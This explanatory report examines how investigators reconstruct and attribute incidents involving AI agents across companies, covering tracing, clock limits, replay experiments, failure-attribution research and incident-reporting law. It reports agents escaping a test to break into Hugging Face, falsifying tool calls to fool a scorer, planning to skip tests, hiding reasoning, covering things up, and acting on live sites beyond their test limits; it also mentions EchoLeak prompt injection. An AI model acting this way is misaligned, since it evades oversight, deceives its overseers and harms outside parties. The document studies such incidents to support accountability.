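Traces are least reliable at the boundary between companies, where joint investigators need them most. A company may restart a trace, replacing the incoming identifier with a new one, so that outsiders can't link its requests to each other. W3C allows this but wants companies to keep it to a minimum, and regards the privacy risk as more theoretical than practical. A company that restarts a trace could still help investigators by privately logging the old identifier next to the new one.

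To save money, many companies also record only a sample of requests. If two companies each independently keep a random 1%, both will have a record of the same request only 1 time in 10,000. If the second company instead follows the sampling flag that the first sends with the request, both will have it 1 time in 100. Neither rate is high enough for investigating an incident. Companies should record every tool call an agent makes, or at least those that change something or reach another company.

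However, companies have good reason not to trust a stranger's flag or identifier. W3C warns that an attacker could overwhelm the recipient by flagging every request to be recorded, or make the records unusable by reusing identifiers. A trace identifier is a random number without a signature, so it can connect two logs that were kept honestly but can't prove who sent a request.

Agents also delegate work to agents at other companies. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this purpose in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A guidance recommends that agents pass on W3C identifiers but does not require it. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A does not describe which tools the other company's agent calls internally. The trace may therefore end when the work reaches that company, and investigators would have to ask the company for the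 rest.

A failed connection can make one decision look like two. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, an agent's software that loses its connection before getting an answer must send the request again with a new request number. If the tool had already carried out the first request, its log could show two orders for umbrellas when the agent had decided on only one. If the software kept the same trace identifier for both requests, that could help investigators recognise the repeat.

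Trace identifiers also work only if the sender's software adds them and every program along the way passes them on. Agents that break into a system with stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did in July, can easily leave them out.

### The flash crash

Stock markets have dealt with these problems for longer, because programs at competing firms have reacted to each other in fractions of a second for years. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Many of the almost 8,000 shares and funds traded that day fell by 5%, 10% or even 15% before recovering most of the loss, according to the summary of the official report reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

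The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together and published a preliminary report after 12 days. According to minutes of a joint meeting that month (CFTC and SEC, 2010), the findings were preliminary because staff still had an enormous amount of data to compile from multiple sources. The full report came out on 30 September, nearly five months after the event, which had lasted minutes.

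Time stamps were part of the difficulty. ForexLive (2010) reported that for more than five minutes, starting at 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities reached the public 5 to 20 or more seconds late. An investigator who used the public times could have placed a price change after trades that it had influenced. As in the 2003 blackout, a backlog had delayed records just when events were moving fastest.

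The regulators traced the crash to a trader who was selling 75,000 futures contracts, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Each minute, the trader's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in a minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next, and if other programs' trading pushed the volume up to 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500. To see such a loop, investigators need several firms' records in the right order. They also need records of orders that never led to a trade. In 2015 US authorities accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash with large orders he intended to cancel.

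### An audit trail for every order

The crash prompted the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single US database of orders in shares and options, as Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, pointed out in a letter to the SEC. It covers orders from start to finish, including changes and cancellations. When a broker passes an order to another firm, both report an identifier for the transfer, and the database uses it to join their records, so the firms don't need to use the same internal order number.

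The plan for the audit trail also set limits on clock errors. The EU introduced its own limits in January 2018, and a change to the law in 2024 extended the duty to synchronise clocks to companies that publish or combine trade data. The US limits are measured against the national standard clock and the EU's against UTC:

| Activity | Maximum clock error |
|---|---|
| US exchanges | 100 microseconds |
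| US brokers, electronic orders | 50 milliseconds |
| US manual orders | 1 second |
| EU exchanges | 100 microseconds or 1 millisecond, depending on the exchange's speed |
| EU high-frequency trading | 100 microseconds |
| Most other electronic trading in the EU | 1 millisecond |
| EU trading by voice | 1 second |

Both systems set stricter limits on clock error for faster activity. Even so, the clocks of two US brokers can both meet the rule and still differ by a tenth of a second, which is long enough for a trading program to react many times. The shared identifiers can show which broker handled an order first, but not which of two unrelated orders came first.

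The database has cost far more than the roughly $55.8 million a year that the SEC estimated in 2016. By 2025 the annual cost had passed $248 million, according to the law firm Katten, mainly because trading and message volumes had grown. Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. In July 2025 a court struck down the SEC's method of dividing the cost, largely because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The SEC then adopted a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each transaction equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

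The audit trail's future is uncertain. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613, which established the trail, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC would take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress, and firms would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). In June, Better Markets had urged the SEC not to dismantle the system any further.

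An inquiry into AI agents could use the markets' clock limits and linked identifiers without a database of everything that agents do. The EU has clock rules but no single order database like the American one. Instead, its exchanges keep order records and give them to regulators on request. A similar approach would suit agents better than a central database, since their transcripts reveal much more than share orders do.

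### How precise do agents' clocks need to be?

Agents are usually much slower than trading programs because the model has to produce text before each action. A sample record in Greptime's guide shows a short model call taking 1.23 seconds, and a call that involves long reasoning can take minutes. But a program that an agent has written or started can send hundreds of requests a second without waiting for the model.

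Lamport's paper gives a way to decide how closely clocks must agree. If two clocks differ by less than the shortest time a message takes to travel between them, no message can appear to arrive before it was sent. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message between computers 4,000 kilometres apart takes at least 20 milliseconds. Two clocks each within 10 milliseconds of UTC would be accurate enough at that distance. Computers in the same city would need much more accurate clocks, or investigators would have to rely on matched messages.

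Limits based on speed, like those in the markets, might look like this for agents:

| Activity | Suggested maximum error from UTC |
|---|---|
| Approvals and other actions by people | 1 second |
| Model calls, and tool calls between companies | 10 milliseconds |
| Programs that react to each other without waiting for a model | 1 millisecond |

NTP can usually meet the second limit on ordinary computers. Meeting the third may require better equipment or the Precision Time Protocol, which some grid operators may use for their recorders.

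Even with these clocks, investigators could not put every action in a large incident in order. If 1,200 agents each acted once every five seconds, there would be 240 actions a second, or about one every four milliseconds. Two clocks that are each allowed an error of 10 milliseconds can differ by 20, so the order of many neighbouring actions would be unknown. For most of those pairs of actions, the order wouldn't matter, because the agents had no contact and were not using the same files or accounts. Where agents did have contact, investigators could often work out the order from a matched message or a shared server's numbered log.

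For now, recording a time for every action would help more than slightly improving clocks that are already good. An ordinary computer with a synchronised clock could have recorded the times of the agents' actions in July far more accurately than METR could estimate them afterwards.

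## How can investigators test what caused an incident among many agents?

Even a perfect timeline doesn't show what caused a failure, because an event can come just before the failure and have nothing to do with it. After the 2003 blackout, engineers could test an explanation by rerunning a computer model of the grid. AI agents are harder to rerun because the same agent may act differently when it gets the same task twice, and its actions often depend on systems that other companies run and keep changing.

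*Chronicle* (2026), which presents a tool for turning failed runs into repeatable tests, lists several reasons why a rerun rarely reproduces an incident. The agent's tools read data that has changed since the incident. Retries can alter how many times a step runs. The model's output also varies, even when the developer sets its temperature (how randomly it chooses words) to zero.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this remaining variation partly to batching, in which providers process many customers' requests together. The size of a batch can affect how the computer rounds its calculations, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. When a model ran alone on a local computer with a fixed seed (the number that starts its random choices), it replayed exactly. Investigators who can run their own copy of a model therefore have an advantage over those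 who can only send requests to the developer's service.

### Replaying a run from its records

In the simplest kind of replay, investigators rerun the agent's ordinary code using the recorded model replies and tool results, without making new calls to the model. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), they need every exchange with the model and the tools, the order of those exchanges and how they depended on each other, plus the task and the software's settings. In *Chronicle*'s tests, full replay reproduced each of six failed runs identically 20 times.

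Full replay can expose a fault in the scaffolding, but it can't show whether the model would make the same decision again, because the decision comes from the record. To test that, investigators can run some steps live and use recorded answers for the rest. In the umbrella case, they could let the model decide on the order again while giving it the shipping firm's original reply and blocking the purchase. If the agent sends the shipping firm a new request that has no recorded answer, the investigators need the firm to provide a test copy of its service.

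To start a rerun in the middle of a task, investigators have to restore the files, databases and running programs to their condition at that moment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show how easily this goes wrong in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed program instead of a model so that variation in the model's behavior could not affect the results.

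Five copies restored from each saved state always behaved identically to each other, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. When the researchers also saved that position, every restored run matched the original.

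An investigator who checked only whether the reruns agreed with each other would have wrongly trusted them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who uses reruns to explain a failure to report how often an unchanged rerun matches the original. The mismatches never changed the final result in their experiment, so some may be harmless, but the experiment did not test how a real model would react to them.

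### Counting failures and changing one thing

One rerun proves little when a system can behave differently each time, so investigators have to rerun it many times and count how often the failure recurs. Suppose they restore the retailer's agent to the moment before it ordered the umbrellas and run it 100 times. It orders ten thousand in 30 of those runs. They then correct the shipping service's garbled reply, leave everything else unchanged and run it another 100 times. If the agent now orders ten thousand in only five runs, the garbled reply explains most of the risk but not all.

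Investigators need many more reruns to reproduce rare failures. If a failure has a 1% chance of happening in each run, there is about a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 reruns. It takes about 300 reruns to bring that down to 5%.

| Test | What it can show | What investigators need |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from records alone | Whether the ordinary code handled the replies correctly | All model replies and tool results in order; the same code and settings |
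| Repeated runs from a saved state | How often the failure recurs | The same model version, instructions, memory and files; the same tools or test copies of them |
| Repeated runs with one change | Whether that factor affects the failure rate | The same material, plus unchanged runs for comparison |

In a joint inquiry, several companies would have to supply these things, and any one of them could prevent the test. METR could not run the last two tests because OpenAI locked away its research model after the July attack.

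Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change only what an agent has seen. Investigators can correct an earlier error in the agent's history, insert a new error, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or keep a statement word for word but attribute it to someone else. In one experiment they cite that changed attribution, models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a false claim when it no longer appeared to be their own thought.

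Changing only the agent's history doesn't work if the error has already changed the outside world. If the agent paid the wrong supplier, correcting its notes but leaving the payment in place creates a situation that never existed, so investigators would have to restart from before the payment.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used reruns to measure how well AI models diagnose failures. They collected 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop. A model read each run, picked one step and proposed a different action. They then restored the shop to its state before that step, made the change and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. They also did five reruns with the original action, because a restarted agent sometimes succeeds by luck. The score was the difference between the two success rates. If four of five changed runs succeeded and one of five unchanged runs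 did, the score would be 60 percentage points.

The highest average score among 13 models was 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model could repair. A successful repair shows that a different action at the repaired step would have saved the run, but the original mistake may have come earlier. The shop was also easy to restore because the researchers controlled all of it, unlike live systems belonging to several companies.

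### Naming the agent and the step

Other researchers have tried to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step by reading transcripts, which takes much less computation than rerunning agents. An error counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The first test set for this, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and experts labelled each run with a single agent and step. In the original tests, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

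Newer methods do better. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) has an AI model examine the points where one agent uses information from another. In one example, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. An investigator who traced the information back to the program would blame the program for the next agent's mistake.

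The table shows BLADE's accuracy. BLADE had the best or joint-best accuracy on steps among the eight methods Guo and colleagues compared, but they did not test every method published in 2026.

| Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, three kinds of team | 59.2% to 84.0% | 56.6% to 80.9% |

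The higher scores in the last row come from artificial failures. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 of them, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting one error. The location of each error is therefore known exactly, but real incidents may have several smaller errors.

Missing records make it much harder to find the cause of a failure. Who&When shows what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that developers could not reliably explain at least 21% of the failures in Who&When because of this gap. They built a set of 220 failures with complete records and tested an AI investigator on it. The investigator found the right step about 17% of the time without the inputs and the description of the system, 30.3% with the complete records, and 33.3% when it could also rerun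 parts of the task. An operator that can see only its own half of a conversation between agents has a similar problem to a reader of Who&When.

Investigators who label failures only by reading transcripts can also mistake a common flaw for a cause. MAST, another project from 2025, sorted failures in 150 transcripts into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that inadequate checking was also common in successful runs, so finding it in a failed run does not prove that it caused the failure.

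Pakhomov and Nijkamp faced the same problem in their analysis of attacks on agents. Replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous.

### When everyone leaves safety to someone else

Sometimes the cause lies in how a team divides its work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this by giving the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a manager split the job among eight coders, who could not message each other. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

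In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which target to prioritize, because no program could meet both.

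Teams usually chose worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's rate of catching sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company could not have predicted either result by testing its model alone.

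Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had an AI model read the sepsis transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so the behaviours account for about 84% of it.

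They also tried changing the teams:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points (possibly chance) |
| Manager writes a safety document for everyone | +15.2 points |
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any file | +26.4 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | +31.8 points |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. In separate consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent.

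The evidence that team design matters is strong, because the researchers changed the design themselves and kept the model the same. The 84% figure is less certain. The researchers did not control which agents tested or fixed the program, so something else could have affected both those behaviours and the results. The AI model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

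One operator ran all the agents in this study, so it could appoint a safety lead. When several companies run the agents, there may be no one with the authority to do that.

### Is an agent's written reasoning good evidence?

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a motive that its actions leave unclear. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an OpenAI agent wrote out a plan to cheat on a programming task by skipping the tests of its code. Without that plan, an investigator might have taken the skipped tests for an oversight. A written plan to cheat is fairly strong evidence of intent. Finding no such plan is much weaker evidence of an honest mistake, because a model can learn to hide thoughts that its developer penalises. Investigators should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model this way.

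Investigators can also test a stated reason with reruns. Suppose the retailer's agent wrote that it was ordering ten thousand umbrellas to get a bulk discount. Investigators could remove the discount from the supplier's offer and run the agent again many times. If it still ordered ten thousand just as often, the discount was probably not the real reason.

Agents' statements to each other need similar caution. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations and could not see each other's files. One agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, but it had never contacted the agent that held the document. Another said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, but it could have fetched pages with a simple script.

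These look like mistakes. But in some scenarios the researchers privately instructed an agent to cover something up, and its false statements could look much the same to an outsider. Telling mistakes from cover-ups required logs of what each agent's environment had contained.

The researchers found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. A false claim from one agent could therefore appear in five companies' transcripts and seem well corroborated. A joint inquiry would have to trace each claim to its origin before counting it as independent evidence.

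### One culprit or several?

Some researchers object to looking for a single responsible agent or step. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts could disagree because they had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

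Investigators could list several possible causes, ranked by how many reviewers identify each one, as In and colleagues suggest. They found that a group of AI reviewers from different developers did this better than one model asked repeatedly. A ranked list would also suit a joint inquiry, because its members may reasonably favour different explanations.

The sepsis experiment raises a more serious difficulty, because every coder could finish its own part correctly while nobody checked whether the complete program would miss dying patients. Blaming the last coder, or the one whose part contained the treatment threshold, would overlook the lack of that check, which was the main problem.

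Even so, someone has to carry out each fix. In the sepsis experiment, that would be the team's designer, who could appoint a safety lead. Chen and colleagues address part of this problem by considering each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, they attribute the failure to the checker. This helps investigators decide what to repair, but it is partly a judgement about duties, and an inquiry that reported only the checker's failure would not explain why the first agent invented the fact.

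Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, so several organisations have something to fix. If a malicious web page hijacks an agent, filtering the agent's inputs better and blocking known malicious sites can both help, and different companies may be responsible for each. In the umbrella case, the shipping firm could repair its garbled replies, the retailer could require a manager's approval for large orders, and the developer could train the model to question unlikely quantities. They could make these changes without agreeing on whose mistake was decisive.

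## Who can compel an inquiry into an AI agent incident?

Any of the companies in the umbrella case could refuse to help investigators rerun the order. None of the AI laws in California, New York or the European Union lets an authority bring all the operators in an incident into one inquiry. The laws mainly require developers to report certain incidents. To get records about the July attack, California has used older powers against unfair business practices, and the EU has used new powers over model developers.

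### What developers have to report

California's main law on the most powerful AI models is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 calculations to train. They must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this leads to death or injury.
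- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

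The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to include logs or transcripts.

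SB 53 does not let the office demand records or order an outside investigation. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a State Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California. No known case of agents breaking out of a test has clearly met that definition.

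The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" and possible fixes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
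- serious harm to property or the environment.

| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| How officials can demand records | Attorney general's subpoena, under other laws | Attorney general's subpoena, under other laws | Commission request to the model's developer |

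The EU's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act gives the Commission binding powers. It can demand documents from a developer, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the model for that evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

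An expert evaluation could show what a model can do, but it is not an inquiry into an incident. GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

The EU may also have trouble with incidents involving several agents. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, some researchers told the Commission that its draft reporting guidance assumed a single agent, a single failure and a simple link between cause and effect. Under such guidance, five companies might each report a minor fault, or report nothing, even if the faults together had caused serious harm.

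### Below the threshold in California

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state assembly hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had reported deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion, so the only category that might have applied was the one for deceptive models.

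Snow's conclusion was defensible even in light of the reports OpenAI and METR published 16 days later, which contained much more about the agents' deception. The exception for tests might not have applied, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, not deception. But METR thought the agents that falsified tool calls were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the state would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

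The office's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That limit is reasonable, but the law also missed incidents disclosed later, including some at Anthropic and Meta and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Because developers are the first to judge whether an incident qualifies, the state may never hear about a borderline case. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

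Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required annual outside audits of the leading companies' safety practices, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An auditor might have noticed the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before July, but it is less certain that an annual audit would have explained an attack that lasted two and a half days. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

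OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* contrasts this with the US state laws, which may be poorly suited to such events. But OpenAI may not have been legally required to notify the EU. Fischer and Presta note that the attack arguably fell outside the definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

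*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have also questioned whether the AI Act covers tests at all, because it exempts research. That argument looks strongest for OpenAI's unreleased research model, which accounted for most of the agents in the attack. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, although OpenAI was also using it in an internal test. If the exemption covers the tests of both models, the Commission could investigate a product but not the test in which it broke into another company.

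### From subpoena to lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need SB 53 to start an investigation. He announced one in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 29th or 30th. (The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and later news reports give dates a day apart.) On 16 November he sued the company under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

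An inquiry with legal powers can learn about incidents that a company hasn't made public. In its lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Neither METR nor the public could have judged how serious the other incidents were without knowing they existed. They may have been minor, and companies don't usually publish every failed test.

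The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation and its new safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

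Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 53 or more undisclosed incidents, the penalties would total about $265,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer, but the orders to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more.

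The lawsuit may force OpenAI to produce more records, but it can't replace an inquiry meant to learn from the incident. The state has to prove its case against one company, so it has little reason to find out whether a cloud provider or Hugging Face could also have stopped the attack. OpenAI's lawyers also have a strong incentive to limit what its engineers say.

Other US officials have tried to get information. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI in August, and the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up an investigation of several developers by October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Mission Local reported that members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records with little success. Individual members have no subpoena power, but committees do, and the committees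 will have new leaders in January 2027 because Democrats won both chambers in November.

### The Commission's questions

The Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used them that month to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

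OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office some documents voluntarily. (Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.) The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted to know:

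- how many incidents had happened, and where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response
- whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) based this summary on a Commission spokesperson's account. The first question could produce something like California's count of 80 incidents. But the questions go to developers, so the Commission would get only their side of each incident.

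The requests still give the Commission more leverage than METR had, since METR could only negotiate for access. In an open letter, several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties currently rely on the developers' own statements.

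### A White House demand and voluntary guidance

No federal law clearly requires US companies to report that their agents have broken out of a test. The government began asking for such reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, which had failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) A few days later, the force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

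The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator had put in place. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

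The July attack easily fits this definition. The message board that OpenAI staff noticed in late May probably does too, since agents were already using it and reaching the internet. EchoLeak, the flaw that let a malicious email control Microsoft's assistant, would not count, because the guidance excludes incidents caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. This exclusion could complicate an inquiry, because investigators may not know at first whether an outsider was directing an agent.

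The guidance asks companies to:

- preserve evidence and keep logs that are hard to tamper with
- reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause
- write a report afterwards
- strengthen the controls before restarting the system.

These steps resemble a grid investigation, but each company is meant to carry them out on its own systems. The guidance also gives companies a way to report incidents and near misses to the three agencies, which could help the agencies spot patterns across developers.

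A company can report an incident as soon as it discovers it and still be late if it was slow to notice. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a deadline that starts at discovery, like California's, would have made little difference.

### Two review boards

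The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States, is an existing model of compulsory investigation. Airlines must notify it immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. Its investigators can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena people and documents. They invite the manufacturer and airline to contribute engineers, much as NERC borrowed engineers in 2003. Lawyers and insurers are barred from that role.

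The NTSB does not decide who is liable, and US law bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though they can still use many of the underlying facts. The board can't order anyone to act on its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those it receives.

The board also investigated the March 2018 crash in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's human operator had been looking at a phone, and that Uber's weak safety procedures and Arizona's poor oversight had contributed to the crash. The board could look at all these causes because it was not trying to convict any one party.

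A subpoena cannot produce records that are missing or have been erased. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the NTSB wanted to know who had removed and refitted it at the factory the previous September. Boeing could find no record of the work, and it had overwritten the security video, which it normally kept for only 30 days. Investigators in Spain faced much the same problem when power station owners told them that no recordings existed.

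The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to review major cyberattacks, had no subpoena power. Its members were government officials and experts from private companies. Its best-known inquiry examined a 2023 breach in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read US officials' email. Microsoft cooperated, and the board concluded that the breach was preventable.

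That inquiry shows that a voluntary board can still get a company to correct its public account. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. It told the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about a correction. Microsoft sold a great deal of software to the government and had strong reasons to cooperate, so the same persistence might not work on a company with less to lose.

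The board was also easy to stop because it existed under a presidential order, and no law passed by Congress gave it the right to finish its work. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were reviewing Chinese intrusions into US phone companies.

Members of both parties proposed a new cyber and AI review board in November 2026, amid a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A board created by law would at least be harder to abolish. Its value for an incident like July's would depend on whether it could subpoena several companies at once and start an inquiry without an official's approval.

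### What the other proposals would add

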